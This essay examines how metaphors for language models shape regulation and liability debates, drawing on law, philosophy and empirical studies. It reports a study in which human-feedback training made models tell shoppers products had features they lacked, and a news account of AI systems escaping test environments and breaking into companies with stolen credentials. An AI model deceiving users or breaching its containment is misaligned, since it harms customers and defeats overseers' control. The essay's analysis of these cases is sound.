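# How Metaphors for Language Models Affect Regulation and Public Views of AI Risk

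## What these metaphors are and how they could affect a law

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Few people know how these programs work, so journalists, companies, researchers and officials often describe them as something more familiar, such as a parrot, a bullshitter, an oracle, a tool, an agent or a companion. Each description suggests what can go wrong with a model and who should be held responsible. It is harder to establish whether the choice of words changes what people believe or what governments do.

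Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-training stage in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of a text. In post-training, people may, for instance, rate the model's answers so that further training can reward the sort they prefer. Finally, developers combine the model with other software. A chat window and a content filter turn it into a chatbot. Memory, a web browser and control of a computer let it carry out a plan of many steps with little supervision.

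Someone who looks at the pre-training will describe the result differently from someone who looks at the browser. The six metaphors, in their usual senses, are these:

- Parrot: the model repeats patterns from its training text without understanding them.
- Bullshitter: the model produces plausible sentences without regard to whether they are true.
- Oracle: the model gives answers that people accept on its authority.
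- Tool: the model is an instrument, and its user decides what to do with it.
- Agent: the model pursues a goal for somebody and chooses the steps itself.
- Companion: the model keeps people company, and they may grow attached to it.

### Source, target and implications

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. In "AI is a tool", the target is a language model and the source is something like a hammer. A reader who accepts the comparison applies conclusions about hammers to language models, and these conclusions are the metaphor's implications. For example, a person who breaks a window with a hammer is responsible for the damage, the manufacturer is responsible only if the hammer was defective, and the hammer has no intentions to consider. The phrase "AI is a tool" doesn't state any of these implications, which is part of why such phrases are useful in an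 argument.

Many studies of AI metaphors now use the method of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who call the conclusions that follow from a metaphor its entailments. Their example is TIME IS MONEY. Money is a limited resource and a valuable commodity, so the metaphor entails that time is both too.

A metaphor also leaves things out. A language model can write letters that its owner never reads. Hammers do nothing similar, so a reader who thinks of the model as a hammer isn't prompted to ask who checks the letters. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that metaphors highlight some features of a thing and conceal others. It also claims that calling AI a tool or an oracle affects whether people trust it too much or use it too little. A careful reading of the metaphor is enough to support the first claim, but the second is bolder and needs evidence about how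 people respond.

In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Boucher (2021) pointed out that "artificial intelligence" is itself a metaphor. So are machine "learning" and "trustworthy" AI. These terms anthropomorphise, meaning they ascribe human qualities such as intentions or feelings to something that is not human. Boucher worried that people who talk this way will blame the machine when something goes wrong and overlook the organisation that gave it an unsuitable task.

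Most of the terms discussed here are folk metaphors, meaning metaphors used in everyday speech, the press or politics rather than technical definitions. One of the six, "agent", is also a technical and legal term, which creates separate problems.

### From a phrase to a law

People who argue about these metaphors often treat three claims as one: that a metaphor suggests a policy, that it changes what people believe, and that it changes what governments do. A metaphor can suggest a policy without changing beliefs or government action. Five things have to happen for a metaphor to affect a law through public opinion, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

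1. Someone coins the phrase. A dated text is enough to show this.
2. The press repeats it. Showing this takes a count over a large sample of articles, and the count has to separate writers who adopt the phrase from writers who quote it in order to reject it.
3. Readers change a belief. A survey cannot show this alone, because a person who already distrusts chatbots may choose the parrot for that very reason. Researchers need to assign people at random to different descriptions while the facts described stay the same. A change in opinion under those conditions is a framing effect.
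4. The changed belief changes a preference about policy. Here the experiment has to ask about laws as well as about models. Two people who both become convinced that a model understands nothing may draw opposite conclusions: one that it needs no special law, the other that no hospital should be allowed to use it.
5. A legislator or judge acts on the preference. Drafts, transcripts of hearings and written judgments can reveal a metaphor in the reasoning. It is much harder to show that the decision would have gone another way without it. The best available evidence is probably a comparison of similar bills or cases in which the metaphor differed.

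A metaphor's effect can shrink at every step on the way to a law. If a phrase reaches a third of the public and changes the views of one in ten of those people, it changes the views of about three people in a hundred. Some of them may not want a different law, and legislators may not listen to those who do. The effect may also fade before a law passes, since an experiment may measure opinions minutes after people read a text, while a bill can take years.

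A metaphor can also affect a law without first influencing the public. A lawyer can present an analogy to a judge, and an expert witness can present one to a committee. Counts of metaphors in newspapers and experiments on public opinion are mostly irrelevant to these routes. A policy decision can also come before the metaphor. A company that wants light regulation has a reason to call a language model a "tool", and a legislator who has already decided to help the company may adopt the word. The metaphor in the statute would then be a result of that decision. Nerlich's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a survey of recent research, lists the movement of metaphors from academic papers into policy documents among the open questions.

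### Maas's five stages and 55 analogies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, describes a wider range of these routes in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). It distinguishes five stages at which metaphors enter technology policy, the earliest of which comes well before newspaper readers form an opinion.

That earliest stage is innovation, where metaphors affect what people try to build and fund. After General Motors abruptly cancelled its EV1 electric car, describing electric cars as "computers on wheels" is supposed to have kept engineers and investors interested in them. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, an anti-American campaign in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man with machine. Soviet researchers came to regard computers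 as tools to think with rather than thinking machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

At the second stage, metaphors influence who studies a technology's effects. For example, the likeness between software code and legal text encouraged lawyers to study code's effects on society. At the third stage, metaphors affect which issues reach the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though this approach helped less in the campaign against "killer robots".

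The fourth stage is policymaking. Officials who call an AI system a product will naturally turn to product-safety rules. Maas objects that these rules can miss risks that arise during development, and that they are poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms.

The last stage is legislation and court decisions. Judges in common-law countries routinely reason by analogy, and they did so with search engines long before chatbots. In lawsuits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics of the lawsuits instead compared a program to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If the program is a collage tool, the company has copied the pictures, but if it is more like an inspector, its training may be fair use, which copyright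 law permits, or may fall outside copyright law entirely.

These examples vary in how well they show cause and effect, and several are weak evidence. The Soviet rejection of the man-machine comparison coincided with a state campaign against American science, so it is hard to see how anyone could isolate the metaphor's effect. Maas does not claim that metaphors determine policy, and cites an experiment in which describing crime as a beast or a virus changed people's recommendations, but law-and-order measures remained the most popular under both metaphors.

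Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups, noting what each one emphasises to policymakers. The table gives a few of the analogies.

| Group | What the analogy describes | Example | What it emphasises to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box | Opacity, loss of human control, lack of accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Stochastic parrot | Bias, mimicry of intelligence, fundamental limits |
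| Operation | How AI works | Agent | Goals and incentives, conflicts between an agent and the person it acts for, harmful interactions among several agents |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool | Reliability and engineering; AI is not a subject |
| Function | What people use AI for | Companion | Privacy, over-trust, deception, human dignity |
| Impact | Unintended effects of AI | Societal pollutant | Damage to the quality of online information |

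The right-hand column gives Maas's reading of the literature, not measurements of how policymakers understood the words. "Oracle" and "bullshitter" have no separate entries. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, and broadly enough that the list includes descriptions many people would take literally, such as "software" and "labor substitute".

One analogy can also support opposite conclusions. A campaigner could call a system a "black box" to demand disclosure, and a company could use the same term to argue that disclosure is impossible. The term draws attention to a lack of accountability, but Maas notes that it can distract from the human decisions behind a system and make the technology look unalterable.

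Maas writes that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems too generous to "collage tool", which implies that the program stores copies of its training pictures, a factual claim that critics of the lawsuits deny. Maas does warn elsewhere in the review that an analogy can suggest a technology has features it lacks.

### Kinds of harm and who pays for them

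Arguments about whether a model is a tool or an agent are mostly about who is responsible for what it does. Three parties could be held responsible: the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who offers it to the public or builds it into a service; and the user, who gives it instructions. One company may be both developer and deployer.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model that gives its overseers convincing answers it "knows" to be false is misaligned. Many harms are neither. For example, an AI system running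 a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake.

Their definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above because it requires the system to cause harm knowingly. But they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model picked up in training, so a technical definition also depends on a word borrowed from human psychology. The tool metaphor has a different problem, because a hammer can be misused but not misaligned. Someone who takes the metaphor strictly has no category for harm that neither the maker nor the user intended and that came from the system's own pursuit of a goal.

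If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, the customer might sue for negligence or under product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so that claim would depend on what the shop or the developer did, such as whether anyone tested the chatbot or ignored earlier complaints. Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. If the court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the customer would argue that the chatbot was defective, rather than that the people behind it were careless.

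A customer cannot sue a chatbot, because only a legal person (a human being or an organisation such as a company) can hold duties, be sued and pay damages. Someone may sincerely blame a language model, but any compensation has to come from a developer, deployer, user or insurer, or the victim bears the loss.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The metaphor "agent" compares software to a person who gets things done for someone else. Companies encourage this comparison. OpenAI, for example, has presented its agent software as a step towards a "super-competent colleague".

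"Agent" has a technical meaning in computer science. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, derives the word from the Latin *agere*, to do, and calls an agent "just something that acts". It adds that people expect computer agents to work autonomously, perceive their surroundings and pursue goals. In this sense, a language model with a browser and an instruction to book a flight is literally an agent, whether or not it resembles a travel agent.

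Lawyers use "agency" to mean a relationship between persons. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, defines it as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the familiar example of an estate agent who negotiates the purchase of a house for a buyer.

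*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the practical difference with an example. At 3 p.m., an employer tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and gives no further instructions. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although the post would have cost $75. Under agency law, the assistant had authority to do this if they could reasonably believe that the employer had consented to it, and the employer must then repay the money. An assistant who exceeds that authority may have to bear the cost, and one who is disloyal may lose pay or owe damages.

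Much of this stops working when the assistant is software. Software does not consent to the relationship, and it has no money to lose, so the threat of liability does not influence how it behaves. Desai and Riedl add that the standard computer-science account of an agent leaves out the third party, here the courier company, which needs to know whom it is dealing with and who will pay.

Two law articles from 2026 disagree about whether AI agents are tools. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls them "not mere tools, but actors", while Desai and Riedl write that they "are not human; they are tools". But both articles use the law of agency as a source of questions about control and loyalty, and neither argues that courts should simply apply it to software. The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but only "at present". Some scholars whom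 Kolt cites think the law should already treat certain programs as agents.

Their proposal could leave no one able to pay for some of the harm AI systems cause, because a principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law therefore stops being useful just when AI systems become hardest to control, because it would presume that the system itself is responsible, and the system cannot pay.

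In 1897 the English judge Lord Herschell complained that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". Its varied use also makes AI metaphors harder to study. A newspaper report on a company's new "agent" may refer only to software with a browser, while a reader who has recently bought a house may picture somebody with a duty of loyalty. Nerlich found no detailed analysis of "agent" as a metaphor. A simple count of the word in articles, statutes or judgments will mix all three meanings.

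## Parrot and bullshitter: metaphors that deny understanding

People who call a language model a parrot or a bullshitter usually mean it as a warning, but the two metaphors imply different things. Calling it a parrot implies that it doesn't understand what it repeats, while calling it a bullshitter implies that it doesn't care whether what it says is true, though it may understand it. Many listeners also infer that such a system can't do very much. None of these three claims follows from another. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic without understanding anything, and a successful con man understands his victims but has no interest in the truth.

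### The argument for "stochastic parrot"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The famous phrase "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means involving chance, belongs to only one part of their argument. Much of the rest concerns the cost of large models and the text they learn from.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that training one large model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The researchers asked whether people in the Maldives, which is likely to be underwater by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the country's language.

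Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make the sample worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably also removed many pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues say that developers take on "documentation debt" when they collect too much text for anyone to document afterwards.

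The argument about understanding starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training data contain only the forms, so a model can learn which forms tend to go together but has no access to what they mean. Its output seems to make sense because readers interpret any text by imagining a writer who meant something, even when there was no such writer. On this view, a language model stitches together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

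Most of the harms in the paper occur because the reader makes a mistake in that last step and nobody is accountable for the text. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software rendered his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so the reader had no sign of the error. Other harms include stereotypes that models pick up and repeat, private details that an attacker can extract from a model, and easily produced propaganda for extremist recruiters.

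Bender and colleagues addressed their recommendations mainly to researchers. They wanted developers to weigh the energy and money a project would need before starting it, to budget for documentation and collect only as much data as that budget would cover, and to consider beforehand how the project might fail and whom it might hurt. They also suggested watermarking synthetic text so that it could be detected, and called for particular care with systems that imitate people. They discussed regulation in only one sentence, asking whether any policy could effectively control how people use the models.

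Very few of these concerns depend on the claim that models don't understand meaning. Undocumented data and carbon dioxide emissions would be problems even if models understood every word. The claim matters most to the warning about readers, but that warning would still hold without it, because models are often wrong and write fluently even when they are.

### Frankfurt's bullshit and the case against "hallucination"

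The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he contrasts it with lying. A liar misrepresents the facts, or his beliefs about them, so he has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A bullshitter misrepresents his purpose. He seems to be informing people but is trying to impress them or sell them something, and what he says may happen to be true.

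In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing, humanlike text rather than to convey truths. They concluded that it is indifferent to truth in either case, so its true statements are bullshit as much as its false ones. They were more tentative about the hard kind, since that depends on whether a program can intend anything.

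The first case relies on the model having no intention of conveying truths, but that doesn't settle whether its output tracks the facts, which is what users need to know. A thermometer has no such intention either, yet its readings follow the temperature, and nobody calls them bullshit. The second case relies on a description of the model's design that mostly concerns pre-training, but developers can reward accuracy later on.

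Their objection to "hallucination" is more persuasive. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, compares ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose eyesight normally connects him to the world but fails when he sees a dagger that isn't there. ChatGPT invents a court case by the same process it uses to name a real one, so "hallucination" wrongly suggests an unusual breakdown in a system that otherwise perceives the world.

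They give three reasons why the word matters: it misinforms the public, it encourages people to treat chatbots as human, and it may shift blame from users and programmers to the program. The article doesn't measure any of these predicted effects on readers. "Bullshitter" seems open to the second and third objections too, since it describes a person with a vice, so "bullshit machine", which they also use, is safer.

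Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because a chatbot's errors should not be explained by comparison with the human mind. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On this account, whether a language model bullshits depends on the model, and researchers can try to find out by experiment.

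### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's definition into a number. For each statement they needed two quantities. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model assigns to the statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and it stands in for the model's belief. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

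BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two over many statements. If a model asserts what it rates as probable and denies what it rates as improbable, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar does the reverse, so *r* is near −1 and the index is again near 0. This fits Frankfurt's point that liars keep track of the truth. The index approaches 1 only when what the model says has nothing to do with what it rates as probable.

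They then tested this in 3,600 simulated shopping scenarios. In each one, a customer asks for a product with some feature, and the assistant is told that the cheapest item has the feature, that it lacks it, or neither. The team compared two of Meta's small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. Here the ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction.

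| What the assistant knew about the cheapest item | Said it had the feature, before RLHF | Said it had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

For Llama-3-8b, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training, and the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

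This is good evidence that training can make a model indifferent to truth, but it counts against part of the original bullshit argument. Before RLHF, the model usually reported the information it had, and when it had none, it said so 62% of the time. So the indifference came largely from the reward, not from next-word prediction. Liang and colleagues add that the problem was less confusion about the truth than a lack of commitment to reporting it. If they are right, the model's claims departed from something inside it, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater saw little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. The index can show that a model is a bullshitter only if the model also has something like beliefs, and someone who strictly accepts the parrot metaphor shouldn't grant that it does.

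These findings call for caution because the models were small and are now old, and because a probability read off the first word of a multiple-choice answer is a poor proxy for a belief. The team also used another language model to count four rhetorical tricks, such as weasel words. Human raters barely agreed with one another about these tricks, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This affects the counts but not the index.

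*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and claims that RLHF builds in indifference to truth by design, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This seems too strong, since a rater who notices a false answer can mark it down. Some developers also reward truth, at least in mathematics and programming, by using a program to check the model's answers, for instance by running its code, and rewarding only the correct ones.

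Two papers try to measure the same gap in other ways. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks a model how likely its answer is to be correct and how firmly it would defend it, then subtracts the first number from the second. A model that reports 60% and 90% has a gap of 30 points. Both numbers are the model's own reports and may not match anything inside it. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) uses a probe, a small program trained to read signs of truth and falsehood from the model's internal activity, and compares the reading with the model's stated explanation. The method is meant to detect when a model sides with a user whose claim it "knows" to be false. On average, it scored between 0.55 and 0.74 at telling such answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is better than the baselines but too low to justify fining a company.

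### What language models can do in 2026

The claim that language models can do little has proved wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions to a problem and a separate program scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several others. A system that only repeated its training data could not have produced these improvements, because nobody had found them before.

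These results bear less on the other two claims. The scoring program determines which solutions are kept, and it would work just as well if the language model were completely indifferent to truth. Developers can get reliable results from an unreliable model when they have a reliable way to check its output. No such check exists for most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether a rash is serious.

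Lin also explains why it is a mistake to infer from "parrot" that a model is weak. "It predicts the next word" describes how a model learns, but people treat it as a limit on what a finished product can do. In one test of genetics questions, a model with access to genetic databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model with database access was still predicting the next word, but some of the words it predicted were requests to a database.

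Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the claim about understanding more directly. They described invented languages to five models without giving examples, and chose rules that went against the usual patterns of text. In one test, they gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When they asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in a typical response. When they said the same pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share was about 57%. A model that only parroted its prompt would have produced similar stories both times. In a harder test, some models produced exactly the right translation even though it shared no characters with the prompt. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, did much worse, and its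 stories showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics cannot explain this behaviour, and they seem to be right. They do not claim that the models understand as people do. A defender of the 2021 argument could also reply that the tests contain only text, so a model may learn the rules of an invented language without connecting any word to a thing in the world. The experiment refutes the popular version of the parrot metaphor, in which a model only shuffles familiar phrases, but it leaves open whether there is a richer kind of meaning that text alone can't supply.

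Accuracy remains a problem. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 by having them write autobiographical entries for 60 days of a real person's life, which raters compared with the documented record. Every day's entry failed, as had those of a 2025 system. The test was harsh because the models received sample entries and one quotation for each day but almost nothing about what had happened, so they could hardly pass without declining to write the scene. Still, these were current models, and they invented events when they could have admitted ignorance, which is the danger described in the bullshit argument. The concerns about biased data, private information and unaccountable text also remain, and some are more serious when the model is capable, because people will use it for more.

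### Which policies depend on which claim

Rules on documenting training data rest on the observation that a model picks up the biases of its text, not on any of the three claims. The parrot metaphor usefully draws attention to that text, but it can also suggest that the text alone explains how a model behaves. Lin prefers the approach of the American standards agency NIST, whose guidance on generative AI also calls for documentation of later training, the sources a system looks things up in, and its behavior after release.

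The case for a duty of accuracy draws more on the bullshitter. In 2024 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a legal duty on developers to align their models with truth. They were worried about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with small errors that add up to a less reliable public record. Such a duty could take several forms, and the experiments above bear on the choice:

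- A duty to be correct would make a company answer for every false statement. It needs no theory of what the model believes, but it would be very demanding for a general-purpose chatbot.
- A duty of sincerity would require a model to say only what it rates as probable. This comes closest to Frankfurt, but a court would need a reliable way to read the model's estimates, and the best of the scores above is 0.74.
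- A duty of care would require reasonable steps, such as checking citations against a database, testing how often the model admits ignorance, and not training it on customer satisfaction alone.

A duty of care looks most workable, partly because Liang and colleagues identified a training choice that a regulator could ask about. Courts have already dealt with some of these errors without a special duty. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misinformation, and after a lawyer filed invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, several American courts ordered lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin objects that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general, when the danger is fabricated sources.

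Consumer protection has to cover statements that are true but misleading. In the simulated shop, the most harmful form of deception after RLHF was paltering, or misleading someone with accurate but selective facts, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and omits its risks. The estimated damage paltering did to the customer's decision nearly doubled after the training. A rule that only required each sentence to be literally true would not prohibit it. European law on unfair commercial practices is better suited to the problem, since factually correct information can count as misleading if the overall presentation is likely to deceive.

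The view that governments can ignore the risk of an AI system causing serious harm on its own is the only policy position that depends on the claim that language models can do little. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) worry that the parrot metaphor encourages this view. They think it suited early language models but not newer ones, which write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves. People who picture a parrot may underestimate these newer models and take fewer precautions, and the image "might dampen the demand for regulation". Lin also thinks the metaphor understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

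This is a plausible guess about psychology, but Kempt and Lavie offer no survey or experiment to support it. Few members of the public describe AI as a parrot. Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase, also drew the opposite lesson, since they wanted developers to slow down. Their paper ends with several pages of recommendations, so Lakel (2025) is unfair to complain in *From LLM to LDM* that the parrot thesis provides no basis for decisions about governance. However, those recommendations do not cover a model that acts. Nearly all the harms Bender and colleagues listed depend on a person reading, believing or spreading the text, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's servers can delete files without anyone reading its output.

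Someone who still believes that models understand nothing can accept all of this. Kempt and Lavie themselves hold that the new models reason without understanding, and they point out that a system with no hidden agenda could do great damage by pursuing its assigned task regardless of the consequences. To assess that risk, a regulator needs to know what the system can do with its tools and permissions, and can find out by testing the whole product.

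## Oracle, tool, agent and companion: what each implies about harm and responsibility

"Parrot" and "bullshitter" describe how a model produces text, while the other four metaphors describe how people use it. People consult an oracle, operate a tool, delegate to an agent and confide in a companion, so these metaphors suggest more directly who is to blame when something goes wrong.

### Oracle

In ancient Greece, people took questions to the priestess at Delphi and accepted her answers on the authority of the god Apollo. Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia asked whether he should attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, lost, and so destroyed his own empire. The oracle's answer was true, but Croesus was ruined because he acted on it without asking which empire it meant.

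Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* lists "oracle" and "crystal ball" among the metaphors current in 2024, which came mainly from technology companies, marketers and early enthusiasts. Such images helped persuade people to try the products. According to the article, they had largely vanished from academic writing by 2025. But its 2024 list drew on public talk about chatbots and its 2025 list on academic papers, so "oracle" may never have been popular with academics.

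Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an oracle will worry about wrong answers and about the people who accept them. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes a case from 2026 in which an AI-generated intelligence assessment led the US military to believe that a ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a Chinese nuclear weapon. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials looked into the intelligence and found that a chatbot had made it up. The problem was partly the false answer and partly that the military had started planning an operation before anyone checked where the claim came from.

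Seeing a language model as an oracle supports rules that require accuracy tests for chatbots that give medical or legal advice, sources for their answers, and a human check before any serious decision. The company that supplies the answer and the professional who relies on it share responsibility. The metaphor obscures the people whose writing the model learned from, because an oracle's answers are supposed to come from a god. It also implies that the system only responds to questions.

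The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "oracle" in a technical sense. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts it with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad goals without waiting for orders. Confining a very capable system to answering questions is meant to make it safer, but Bostrom and his colleagues did not think this would be enough, because such a system might manipulate people through its answers. Bostrom suggested that even an untrustworthy oracle could help with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in much of mathematics.

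People who call a machine an oracle in the everyday sense are warning that others trust it too much, while Bostrom uses the term for a proposal to limit what the machine can do. A chatbot that can browse the web and run commands may be an oracle in the everyday sense, but not in Bostrom's.

### Tool

Sellers of chatbots have compared them to a toolbox or a Swiss army knife. Making Science Public observes that these images suggest control, since people can pick a tool up and put it down. The tool metaphor suits a company that wants its customers to be held responsible for what they do with its product. It also suits some of the industry's critics, who want to stop companies from blaming a machine for decisions that people made.

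The tool metaphor draws attention to misuse and puts the blame on the user, as when someone breaks a window with a hammer. It also gives the user the credit. Michiel Smit, quoted in Making Science Public, points out that if AI is a mere tool like a paintbrush or a camera, copyright should protect what people make with it.

The tool metaphor hides choices that a chatbot's developer makes and a hammer's maker does not, such as which requests the chatbot should refuse and whether to train it to flatter users. For this reason, one critic calls the tool metaphor "perhaps the most insidious metaphor". It also tends to turn policy questions into advice to individuals to "use it wisely".

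Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people set those goals and the system's limits. The term is useful because it describes the system as acting but doesn't attribute human motives or moral responsibility to it. However, it doesn't settle which of the people involved is responsible, so a developer and a user could both accept the term and still blame each other.

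The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a more developed version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate species and think that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic new policies. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and a reader can accept the recommendation while doubting the prediction.

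Much of the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" depends on the difference between what a model can do and what organisations do with it. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new system, which takes far longer than releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to give societies time to adapt. They also point out that a model often cannot recognise a harmful request, because a fraudulent email may contain the same words as an honest one and differ only in who sends it and why. They therefore put more faith in defences outside the model, such as email filters, than in training the model to refuse. They also recommend familiar engineering measures, such as giving a system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. Their approach gives deployers and public institutions much more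 to do than comparing a model to a hammer would.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed, but milder forms of misalignment have already occurred. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system got out of its test environment and, with stolen login details, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information it needed for a task. Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during testing. A defender of the "normal technology" view can fairly reply that ordinary security measures should have contained these systems. But unlike ordinary tools, these systems can look for gaps in their containment, so engineers would have to guard against them as they would against an intruder.

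In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in Science in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print and libraries. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents. A model, like those earlier technologies, gives people access to information that other people have accumulated. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A model condenses an enormous body of text in a similar way.

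This comparison raises questions that "tool" leaves out, such as who wrote the text, who profits from it, and whether culture will become more uniform if everyone consults the same few summaries. No single user can be held responsible for such effects, so the policies it suggests concern institutions, such as how to pay authors and how to keep independent sources of information alive. The comparison can also be hopeful, and the literary scholar Ted Underwood finds the idea of "interactive, tunable libraries" dizzyingly attractive. But it is much less helpful when a model takes actions that a library cannot, such as sending commands to another organisation's computer.

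### Agent

Companies advertise their systems as agents because customers will pay for finished work, and AI risk researchers use the same word because a system that chooses its own steps may choose bad ones. Both groups therefore have reason to emphasise how independently these systems act.

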